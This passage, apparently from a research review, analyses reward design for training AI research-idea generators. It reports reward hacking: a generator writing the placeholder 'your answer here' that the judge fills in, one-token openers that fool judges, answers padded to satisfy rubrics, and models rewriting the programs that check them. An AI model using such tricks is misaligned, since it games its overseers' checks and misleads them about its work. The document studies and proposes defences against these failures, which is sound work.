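A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because it would measure m more precisely and the generator would reach m = 1 sooner. A benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem either if its labels cover only the part of the task that the judge checks. The perfect precision of Salimi and colleagues' panel has this limitation, because it measures only whether the panel was right about which ideas matched the published papers.

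The form of the reward does matter. If the judge rewards every idea with m of at least 0.6 equally, the generator gains nothing by raising m further, and an idea that just passes has a true quality of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, that quality would be 0.545. A pass/fail reward with a modest threshold therefore limits the loss of true quality, while a graded or comparative reward keeps pushing m towards 1.

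### Placeholders that the judge filled in

In one training run by Salimi and colleagues, the generator stopped writing ideas and instead wrote "your answer here" between two ellipses. While reasoning about this output, the judge supplied the missing idea itself. Its idea resembled the published paper's abstract, which was in its prompt along with the research question, so it found a match and gave a reward of 1. The judge was checking whether a method matched the abstract, but not whether the generator had supplied the method.

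The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training questions). It then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11.

This curve fits the way GRPO works. When the judge accepts only one output in a group, GRPO strongly reinforces that output, and the same placeholder works for every question. Once all eight outputs are placeholders, the group gives no training signal, so nothing pushes the generator back towards real ideas. The generator may have first produced the placeholder by copying the template in its instructions, which has a bracketed description where the idea should go.

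*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar collapse. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The generator ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept rewarding them. Some judges also accepted a single colon.

Whether training finds such a trick depends on how often the generator happens to produce it and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits judges for this risk before training. In its set-up, an empty answer that makes up 4% of outputs and that the judge accepts 10% of the time earns about one reward per training step. The placeholder could be much rarer and still come to dominate the outputs, because the judge apparently accepted nearly all placeholders and almost no real ideas.

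Salimi and colleagues found the trick by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1, and then changed the judge. Under the published instructions, if the text is only a placeholder, the Analysts must not invent an idea and must end the discussion. The Evaluator, which gives the reward, has no such instruction. The paper has no reward curve from after the change.

A simple program could catch some of the failures that the judge misses. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives unfinished outputs a fixed penalty without scoring them, and deducts 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning. The placeholder contains a few words, so catching it would have required a minimum length rather than a check for empty text. The generator could still learn to pad its outputs to reach that minimum.

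### Why did the research ideas become less feasible?

Salimi and colleagues instructed the generator to propose technically feasible ideas, but rewarded it only for matching a published method. The panel's instructions exclude datasets, metrics and experimental set-ups. They write that an Analyst presents a "structured feasibility report", but the published instructions for the Analysts do not mention feasibility.

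The table shows how the evaluation model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored ideas for the ICLR questions, from 1 to 5.

| | Base model | Trained, one idea | Trained, best of ten | Fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, ideas compared in pairs | 5.00 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.80 |
| Feasibility, ideas rated separately | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Novelty, ideas rated separately | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 | 4.05 |

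(The paper attributes these scores to four runs trained on questions from both ICLR and NeurIPS papers, although elsewhere it says that the model learned only from ICLR papers.)

The rescaled pairwise scores can exaggerate a small difference, so the fall from 5.00 to 1.39 may overstate the loss. With a smaller generator, the pairwise score fell from 5.00 to 1.98 while the separate rating fell only from 4.12 to 4.10. In the table, the separate rating fell by 0.20, which is small but probably a real loss, because the four runs differed by only about 0.05 and the rating also fell on the other two sets of questions.

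Picking the most novel of ten ideas doesn't explain the loss, because the ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility without that step.

Salimi and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off between novelty and feasibility that Si, Yang and Hashimoto described in a 2024 study. The last column supports this explanation, because the fine-tuned model learned from examples without any judge and its ideas also became more novel and less feasible. Methods accepted at a leading conference are probably more ambitious than the base model's ideas, so any training that makes ideas resemble those methods may make the ideas harder to carry out.

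A run with the older training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, is harder to interpret. In pairwise comparisons, it scored 1.31 for feasibility, against 5.00 for the base model, and 1.59 for novelty, against 1.00. The generator seems to have lost feasibility and gained little novelty. In the separate ratings, however, its feasibility was slightly higher than the base model's (4.09 against 4.02) and its novelty was lower (3.56 against 3.77), which is consistent with a trade-off between the two.

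The trade-off and the judge's blind spot are compatible explanations. In the model above, the trade-off f = 1 − m² does no harm by itself. A generator rewarded for both m and f would stop at m = 0.5, and would go further only if the judge ignored f. Salimi's panel may not ignore feasibility completely, because if an idea matches an accepted paper, at least one research group managed to carry it out. But an impractical feature doesn't lower the generator's reward if the judge has to disregard it.

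Salimi and colleagues didn't train a generator with a judge that counts feasibility, so their results can't show how much of the drop in feasibility comes from the judge's blind spot and how much from a trade-off with novelty. If feasibility held up in such a run and novelty still improved as much, the blind spot would be the main cause. If the gain in novelty disappeared, the main cause would be the trade-off.

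### Is the judge wrong, or is the rubric incomplete?

The placeholder succeeded because the judge made a mistake, but feasibility can be lost even when the judge makes none. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, measures the two kinds of failure separately in models trained to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. The AI data company Scale AI published the study in May 2026.

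Each question has its own rubric. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges. They weren't used in training and didn't discuss the answers with each other.

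| Comparison | What stays the same | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge against reference judges | The answers and the rubric | The training judge applied the rubric wrongly |
| Reference judges with the rubric against the same models without it | The answers and the judges | The rubric leaves out something that matters |

For the first comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues check the generator's progress every 25 training steps and list the criteria that the training judge now marks as met but didn't at the previous check. They calculate what share of these new credits, by weight, all three reference judges reject. If the new credits are worth 100 points and the reference judges unanimously reject 65 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

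| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges before training, medicine / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Incorrect new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Incorrect new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start / peak / end | 0.214 / 0.293 / 0.277 | 0.214 / 0.319 / 0.316 |

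By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits were undeserved. The weak judge's reward kept rising, but the reward based on the reference judges' marks peaked at 0.379 around step 250 and then fell to 0.360. The score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, also fell after step 200, losing 19% of its gain according to the paper's table (the text gives a quarter). With larger generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that were undeserved also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

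The share of new credits that are mistaken will rise as real progress slows, even if the generator isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Its answers vary by chance, so some criteria switch from not met to met without the generator having learned anything. The falling HealthBench score is therefore clearer evidence of harm than this share.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts. On medical answers, the strong training judge had a macro-F1 of 80.2, within the reference judges' range of 79.7 to 80.9, so some of the incorrect credits under the strong judge may be disagreements between equally good judges. The weak judge scored 76.3, about four points lower, but gave about seven times as many incorrect credits over all the training runs. A small difference between judges on a fixed set of answers can become a large one once a generator trains against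 them.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of the 53,447 incorrect credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The table uses invented examples to show what each type could look like in a research proposal.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a control group and a reason for choosing it. The proposal names a group but gives no reason. |
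| The judge credits something that the answer never states | 34.6% | The rubric asks for the main risk. The proposal describes a risky step, and the judge infers that the author sees the risk. |
| The answer is about the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | The rubric asks how the proposal differs from a particular earlier method. The proposal discusses earlier methods in general. |

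The proportions of the different judging errors hardly changed during training or between the two judges. The generator learned to benefit more from the same kinds of leniency rather than finding new ones. The judge's instructions already required it to reject a criterion if any part was missing, except in lists of examples, but its most common error was still to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate items would probably help more than repeating the instruction.

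In all three types, the answer appears to cover the point. This is harder to notice than placeholders, because someone skimming the answers would make the same mistake as the judge.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

For the second comparison, the three models used as reference judges chose between the trained and untrained models' answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not.

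Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, make up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content make up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

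It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it could mislead. The generator learned to include as much as possible, and longer answers contain more claims and therefore more false ones. The proportion of false claims barely correlated with the number of inclusion criteria an answer met, so the trained model, which made many more claims, may not have been more careless with each one.

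With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model wrote answers that scored 0.75 with the reference judges. In the run with the weak judge, the trained model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The untrained model could already supply much of what the rubrics required. Training may therefore mostly have taught it to guess which points an unseen rubric would contain, and the safest way to do that is to mention everything.

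This evidence is weakened because the judges without a rubric still had criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. This favours the untrained model's shorter answers. No human compared the two models' answers, although a preference for brevity doesn't easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

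The size of the loss also varies a lot. In science, the model trained with the strong judge came closer to matching the untrained model, winning 37.6% of their comparisons when judged without the rubric. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link this smaller loss to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the generator didn't train on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them, so a difference in the questions is a more likely explanation. Each configuration had only one training run, and none varied the rubric's balance, so the study doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline.

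### A signal for when to stop

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the best stopping point using only the generator.

1. Put the rubric in the generator's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the generator assigns to these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
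3. Calculate it again for the same answers, with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all answers.

The self-internalization gap is normally negative. Suppose the generator gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11, because the generator now writes more as it would if it could see the rubric.

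In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward. With the weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. For three sizes of generator, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of the reference reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward was highest.

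The signal can't detect anything the rubric omits, because it compares the generator with a version of itself that follows the rubric. This limitation matters for research proposals. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Would a critic expose the missing part?

A critic should be able to help the judge avoid the marking errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. For example, the judge can check the objection "Criterion 4 requires a reason, and the answer gives none" by rereading the answer. If a critic raised such points reliably, a weak judge might mark as accurately as a strong one, though they didn't test this. But even their strong judge didn't prevent the loss of quality that comes from an incomplete rubric.

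A critic can't do much about a fault that the judge is told to ignore. Suppose a proposal needs 10,000 processors for a year, and the judge may consider only the method. A critic who objects to the computing requirement is right, but a judge that follows its instructions will give the same verdict. If the critic is also in training, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, it gets no reward for the objection and learns to raise other points, so feasibility drops out of the debate as well as the reward.

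In Salimi's earlier four-role panel, for example, the Moderator had instructions to warn any participant who compared datasets or evaluation set-ups. A participant who pointed out that the experiment couldn't be done with any existing data would therefore have broken this rule. The final panel has no Moderator, but its members' own instructions contain the same restriction, which more rounds of discussion or more Analysts wouldn't remove.

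The same limit applies to a critic that names a fault for a validator to check, because the critic can win only on requirements that the validator covers.

A developer could instead let the critic raise any objection and tell the judge to weigh them all. Feasibility would then affect the reward, but its weight would depend on how persuasively the critic argued. In the model above, the generator's behaviour depends heavily on that weight.

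### Adding the missing criteria

The obvious repair is to tell the judge to score feasibility too. Suppose feasibility has a weight of w, so the reward is (1 − w)m + wf. This reward is highest at

m = (1 − w) / 2w

or at m = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Weight on feasibility | Where training ends | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m = 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | m = 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | m = 1 | 0.50 |
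| 0.4 | m = 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | m = 0.5 | 0.625 |

Giving feasibility up to one third of the weight has no effect on where training ends, because the generator always gains more reward by improving the method than it loses in feasibility. The exact threshold depends on the assumed trade-off, but a small weight can have no effect under other trade-offs too. In Mahmoud's medical rubrics, criteria about avoiding errors had 8.6% of the weight, and training didn't improve the answers on them.

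*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines replacing weighted sums with groups of criteria that earn credit only if the whole group is met. A similar rule in the model would reward m only when f is at least 0.6. The generator would then stop at m = 0.63, where true quality is 0.62, almost the best possible. With a minimum standard, the developer also does not have to choose an exact weight, but someone still has to choose the minimum, and the judge has to be able to tell whether a proposal meets it.

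Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the generator's errors, while preserving the original rubric's intent. This should help with loosely worded criteria, but it seems less likely to help if nobody considered feasibility when writing the rubric.

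*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. The generator then can't rely on one template that satisfies the full list. But all the criteria come from the original rubric, so the method can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Occasional review of the whole output

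A developer could ask experts, or a judge with no rubric, to assess some outputs as a whole. The effect depends on whether these assessments become part of the reward.

Feasibility is half of true quality, so if a review of true quality replaces the ordinary reward for a randomly chosen share p of ideas, feasibility gets an average weight of only p/2. In the model, reviews would have to cover more than two thirds of the ideas before an m below 1 gave the generator a higher average reward than m = 1. If reviews covered only one idea in ten, each would have to count more than 18 times as much as an ordinary verdict to have the same effect, and a few bad reviews could then do a lot of damage.

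Reviews are much more useful for deciding when to stop training. Reviewers can find the version near m = 0.5 by comparing ideas from different stages of training, which takes fewer ratings than training on them would. In Mahmoud's medical run with the strong judge, the preference for the untrained model was so clear that about thirty comparisons would probably have revealed it.

Detecting smaller losses takes much more reviewing. If ratings vary by about one point from idea to idea, distinguishing the 0.16-point loss of feasibility in Salimi's expert ratings from chance would take around 300 ideas from each model. Reviewers also need to be asked about feasibility, because a general question about how good the ideas are could miss a loss that more impressive methods conceal.

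### Hiding the reference answer

The judge could fill in Salimi's placeholders with a matching idea because it had the abstract. Hiding the abstract would stop this, but the judge would then have to decide whether an idea is good with nothing to compare it to. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that language models are poor at judging correctness without a reference when they can't answer the question themselves, and that generators learn to exploit the wrong answers such judges accept. Hiding the abstract would therefore make models judge whether a research idea is good, which they do badly, instead of whether it matches the abstract, which they do fairly well.

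It may be better to hide the reference abstract for only part of the process. One model would list the components of the generator's method without seeing the abstract, and a second model would compare that list with the abstract. Given a placeholder instead of a method, the first model would return an empty list or, at worst, invent a method that is less likely to match. Salimi and colleagues didn't try this.

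*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation to create training tasks for agents that operate computers. One agent builds each task's starting state and a correctly finished state. Another writes the program that computes the reward, without access to the first agent's scripts. When a single agent did both jobs, the reward program tended to check whether the agent under training had repeated the construction steps, not whether it had completed the task.

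The check can still be incomplete despite the separation. The reward programs in *CUA-GYM* check only the final state of the computer, so an agent that deletes a user's files and then recreates them gets the same reward as one that edits them carefully. Similarly, hiding the reference for a research proposal would not add a criterion, such as feasibility, that the judge leaves out.

### Reading the outputs that score highest

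Salimi and colleagues caught the placeholder trick by reading rewarded outputs, which is still the simplest safeguard and takes little time. If a trick accounts for one in ten rewarded outputs, reading 22 of them at random gives a 90% chance of seeing it. If it accounts for one in twenty, the same chance requires reading 45.

A sudden rise in the reward is a good reason to read more of the generator's outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment where the judge has a known bias, so they can see when the reward and the real quality begin to diverge. They also tried using an agent to find that point from the training logs. Without such an environment, a reader doesn't know when the divergence began, and a bias that grows slowly may never produce a visible jump in the reward.

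Reading the outputs works best for catching tricks that are obviously absurd, such as answering "your answer here". Problems are harder to spot in a long medical answer that looks thorough but contains a few extra false claims, or in a research idea that may look ambitious because it needs an impossible experiment. It helps to compare the trained model's answer with the untrained model's answer to the same question, and to ask about the parts of the task that the judge didn't score. For a research idea, that could mean asking someone who runs experiments how they would carry it out.

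## How do other rewards for research proposals and expert writing compare?

A developer can train a model to write research proposals without debate. The reward can come from a list of requirements, a model that tells expert texts from generated ones, a reference text, or an experiment. Lists of requirements have the best evidence from human evaluation so far, because independent experts compared plans the model wrote before and after this training.

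### A rubric for every research goal

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, take both the task and the rubric from a published paper.

1. One language model reads the paper and writes up to three research goals. For each, it adds 15 requirements and a summary of the paper's own solution.
2. Another model cuts each list to ten requirements and keeps the best goal.
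3. The generator, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal. It can reason at any length but has to write its plan in 750 words or fewer.
4. A frozen copy of the starting model grades the plan, with the requirements and the summary in front of it. It checks the part of the plan that deals with each requirement against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying the approach, and not wasting money or effort.
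5. A requirement counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.

A plan that meets seven of the ten requirements gets 0.7, or −0.3 if it runs to 800 words.

One goal is to build a fully automated system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. One requirement repeats that the system must be fully automated. Another is that the system should decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation. The goal doesn't mention this, so it presumably comes from the paper's method. The reward therefore still favours plans that resemble the paper, but a plan that takes a different route can earn part of it. Salimi and colleagues' panel would give a plan 0 unless its method matched the paper's.

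The grader is no more capable than the generator was at the start, but the requirements make grading easier than planning. The grader was too lenient at first, so Goel and colleagues told it to list the plan's weaknesses before marking anything. Its marks then came closer to those of a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet. Listing weaknesses is part of what a critic would do, but here no model is rewarded for exaggerating them.

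Goel and colleagues leave it to the researcher who sets the goal to judge whether the research is new or worth doing, and their reward isn't meant to measure either.

### What did the experts prefer?

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the starting model's on 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each expert had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

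| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements of the goal? | 77.1% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

This comparison is fairer than Salimi and colleagues' comparison. The trained model didn't select the best of ten attempts, and the researchers ran the study only once, after they finished developing the method. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a student could mostly follow the plan.

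All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of them. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring that plan on every goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses. The actual counts are close to this, so although the average preference is clear, one expert's opinion of a particular plan is little help in predicting another's. A developer who used single human comparisons as the reward would get a very noisy signal.

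The plans became less feasible, as did the ideas from Salimi and colleagues' generator, but for a different reason. Their panel had to ignore most practical matters, whereas this grader had a guideline about cost and effort. During training, the scores it gave on that guideline rose while those from Claude-4-Sonnet fell. The grader couldn't apply the guideline, so telling a judge to consider feasibility may not be enough.

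The overall scores of the two models also began to diverge after about 120 training steps. Later plans included superfluous details that may have fooled the grader, and Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Choosing a stopping point this way requires a stronger model than the grader. The researchers note that a developer training the strongest model available would need human experts instead.

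Tests of the method's parts used a generator with 4 billion parameters, and Claude-4-Sonnet graded the results. Training raised the share of requirements met from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% without the requirements specific to each goal, and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the generator to imitate the summaries of the papers' solutions lowered the share to 3.4%.

The summaries met only 24.1% of the requirements, fewer than the trained model's plans. Goel and colleagues say this is because the summaries were vague and left out important details. Since the summaries describe research that leading conferences accepted, the score evidently depends heavily on how fully a plan is written out.

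### Training on medicine, testing on physics

Goel and colleagues trained separate models on machine learning papers, medical papers and recent preprints from eight quantitative subjects, including physics and economics. Three frontier models graded the research plans. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, relative to the starting model. On the preprints, it also beat the model trained on preprints.

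Medical knowledge can't explain much of that. The generator must have learned something that applies to plans in general, such as covering every constraint and proposing more thorough tests. Goel and colleagues suggest the training may bring out abilities the model already had. The result is encouraging for fields where nobody can run thousands of experiments, but it could also mean the generator learned what graders like in any field.

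The expert study can't settle this because it covered only machine learning. Frontier models compared the same plans, and their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The size of the gains is also a little unclear, since the paper's abstract gives 12–22% and its results section 10–15%.

### Rubrics that separate experts from models

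Goel and colleagues keep each rubric fixed, while *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model writes rubrics until expert work scores higher than generated work.

Researchers removed one section from each of a set of well-written papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions, they preferred the model-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With an ordinary rubric, the model-written version scored higher every time. A generator trained on these judgments would learn to write less like the experts.

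Li and colleagues repair the rubrics like this.

1. A model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge scores both versions.
2. Another model looks at the cases where the generated version won, and revises the instructions to increase the expert's lead.
3. After several revisions, the generator trains on the resulting rubrics.
4. The process starts again with the trained generator, and ends when no revision can find a gap.

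In a trial with 13 papers, revising the rubrics raised the average score of the expert-written sections on held-out validation papers from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered that of the generated sections from 7.6 to 2.7. The original rubrics listed the facts a section should contain, so they rewarded an introduction that retold the whole paper. The revised rubrics reward leaving out what belongs elsewhere. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the generator learned from its rubrics to mention everything.

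Li and colleagues trained the generator, Qwen3.5-27B, on the first two rounds of rubrics and kept the third for testing. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge, and the expert's version always scores 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
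| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round improved only the score on the rubrics used in training. It also introduced new faults, which showed up under the second set of rubrics and were removed in the second round. This is a good reason to change the rubrics as the generator changes.

Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model (9.6) ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (9.4). The two are level on the third rubrics, the only ones the trained model wasn't trained on. A tie is still impressive for a much smaller model, particularly because these rubrics target its remaining faults.

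In blind comparisons based on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the starting model's 16 to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1. Both tests were small and run by people who designed the method. The trained model improved much less on Wikipedia articles, scoring 4.0 compared with the starting model's 2.7, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect the judge used in training was too weak for that task.

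The rubrics also missed a change in sentence length, which a short program could measure. After training on stories, the generator's average sentence had grown from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. Adding a reward for resembling the human text in such features brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

All these tasks are about writing. In the paper task, the generator sees the rest of the paper, so it never has to come up with the research.

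### A discriminator combined with a check

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use a discriminator instead of a written rubric. They train this model to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given text, then multiply that probability by an ordinary reward. A bug fix that fails its tests earns 0, and one that passes earns 0.8 if the discriminator gives it an 80% chance of being human-written. The discriminator keeps learning alongside the generator.

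Multiplying the two means that a human style can't make up for a wrong answer, and that an answer that passes by cheating gets little reward if the discriminator recognises the cheating. Damani and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems where the model could rewrite the program that checked its answers. With the check alone, cheating became dominant. With the discriminator, the true success rate rose from 20% to 60% and cheating fell to about 1%, even though 10% of the example solutions cheated.

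In bug fixing, combining the test and discriminator rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human ones. Training on tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. Training only on the discriminator, which rewards resemblance to expert work, produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy.

Their story experiment is closer to a research proposal because it has no answer key. A judge model compared each generated story with a human one, and its verdict replaced the tests. The generator's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. A generator trained on the judge's verdict alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

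The discriminator can also base its judgments on trivial differences. When it read the full stories, it relied on their length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated. Damani and colleagues made training steadier by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They say they reduced the instability of this kind of training but didn't eliminate it.

### What happens when the discriminator can't tell?

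Both methods set two models against each other, although the models don't argue about a particular output. The discriminator, or the model that revises the rubrics, succeeds by finding differences between expert and generated work, and the generator succeeds by removing them. These methods look for faults common to many proposals, while debate needs a critic to find a fault in one.

Suppose a feature z appears in a share ρ(z) of human texts and a share π(z) of generated texts. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its best estimate that a text with this feature is human is

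D(z) = ρ(z) / (ρ(z) + π(z))

If 10% of human stories and 50% of generated stories are ominous, an ominous story gets a reward of 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and any other story gets 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. The generator learns to write fewer ominous stories. Once 10% of its stories are ominous, both kinds get 0.5.

When all the features match, every text gets 0.5, so in Damani and colleagues' method, outputs that pass the check earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. Standard GRPO calculates the same advantages from these rewards as from 1 and 0, so only the check still affects training. Without a check, every output would earn 0.5 and the generator would learn nothing more.

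A rubric writer can stop finding differences between generated and expert text before the generator is as good as the experts. When Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer and a story generator at the same time, the rubric writer eventually couldn't tell the generated stories from the human ones. But on the fixed rubric from their main experiment, the generated stories scored only 6.0, compared with 8.2 for the generator trained in separate stages and 10 for the human text.

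Under this formula, a proposal gets no reward if no expert has ever proposed its kind of method, because ρ is then 0. A discriminator that is given the content of a proposal will therefore penalize originality. It would be safer to give it only features such as how precisely the proposal describes its tests, and to judge originality in some other way.

### Keywords from a reference answer

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with simple programs. Before training, a language model picks keywords from up to three good answers to each prompt and writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. The reward averages a content score and a style score.

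The content score is the number of reference keywords that appear in the output in the same order, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has four keywords and the output has three of them in order, the output scores 3/4. If the output repeats keywords until it has twelve, it scores at most 4/12. Without this division, the generator stuffed its answers with keywords and averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks instead of 31.1. With a trained reward model, the average was 28.8.

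Preparing the data cost $21.36, and computing the reward made each training step only 0.71% slower than assigning random rewards. The usual problem with reference answers is severe for research ideas, though, because a proposal can describe the same method in different words. This is presumably why the judge based on technical terms missed most of the matches in Salimi and colleagues' benchmark.

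### Rewards from reviewers and individual researchers

A reward can also predict what people in the field would think of an idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an idea generator that learned from 1,000 papers and was then trained with reward models built from reviewers' comments on 4,271 conference papers. Citations are another possible measure of what a community values, but a new proposal has none, so a model would have to predict them. Well-known authors also attract citations for reasons unrelated to the idea.

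*TIGER* (2026) predicts one researcher's taste. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language, so that persuasive wording can't raise the score. The reward also penalizes misrepresenting earlier work, repackaging existing ideas, proposing something of little value, and using a method that doesn't fit the question.

The neutral rewriting deals with the same problem as the word limit Kenton and colleagues put on their critic, perhaps more directly, because it also removes rhetoric short enough to fit within the limit. But the rewriting model could improve a vague idea by adding details the generator left out.

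### Rewards from experiments

All the rewards so far depend on how a proposal reads. Si and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which language models' ideas often convinced expert reviewers but proved ineffective when researchers carried them out. Goel and colleagues found that experts expected better results from the trained model's plans in 73.4% of comparisons, but nobody carried out those plans, so the earlier studies are a reason to be careful with this finding.

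Running the experiment avoids the problem but can take a lot of compute. In Si and colleagues' language model task, each idea takes about 3.3 GPU-hours and a full batch takes over 400. Their other task, improving a method for training a small model on mathematics, needs only one GPU per idea, according to *Continually self-improving AI*.

The result also depends on which model writes the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. The generator may therefore learn to propose ideas that its particular coding model can implement easily.

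Training on these results didn't improve the best ideas. Si and colleagues had more success with evolutionary search, which doesn't change the generator's parameters. They put successful ideas from earlier rounds into the prompt and asked for variants, along with some completely new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. It also cut the time needed to train the language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. The search used stronger models than the training did, so the comparison doesn't prove that search is the better method.

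Agents can also fake experiments, so a reward based on experiments they run themselves needs protection against faking. Li and colleagues gave language models 169 transcripts in which research agents had cheated and asked them to find the commands responsible. In most of the transcripts, the researchers had inserted the cheats. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored an F1 of 64.9 out of 100.

In medicine, trying out a half-trained model's plans would be unethical as well as slow. Past results are easier to use. One benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* tests whether a model proposes directions that evidence has already ruled out, such as treatments that later trials overturned. Used as a reward, this test would catch known dead ends but couldn't identify promising new ideas.

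### Debate that only ranks

Google's AI co-scientist uses simulated debates to rank hypotheses. Goel and colleagues contrast their own training method with such systems, which improve the procedure around a model without changing its parameters.

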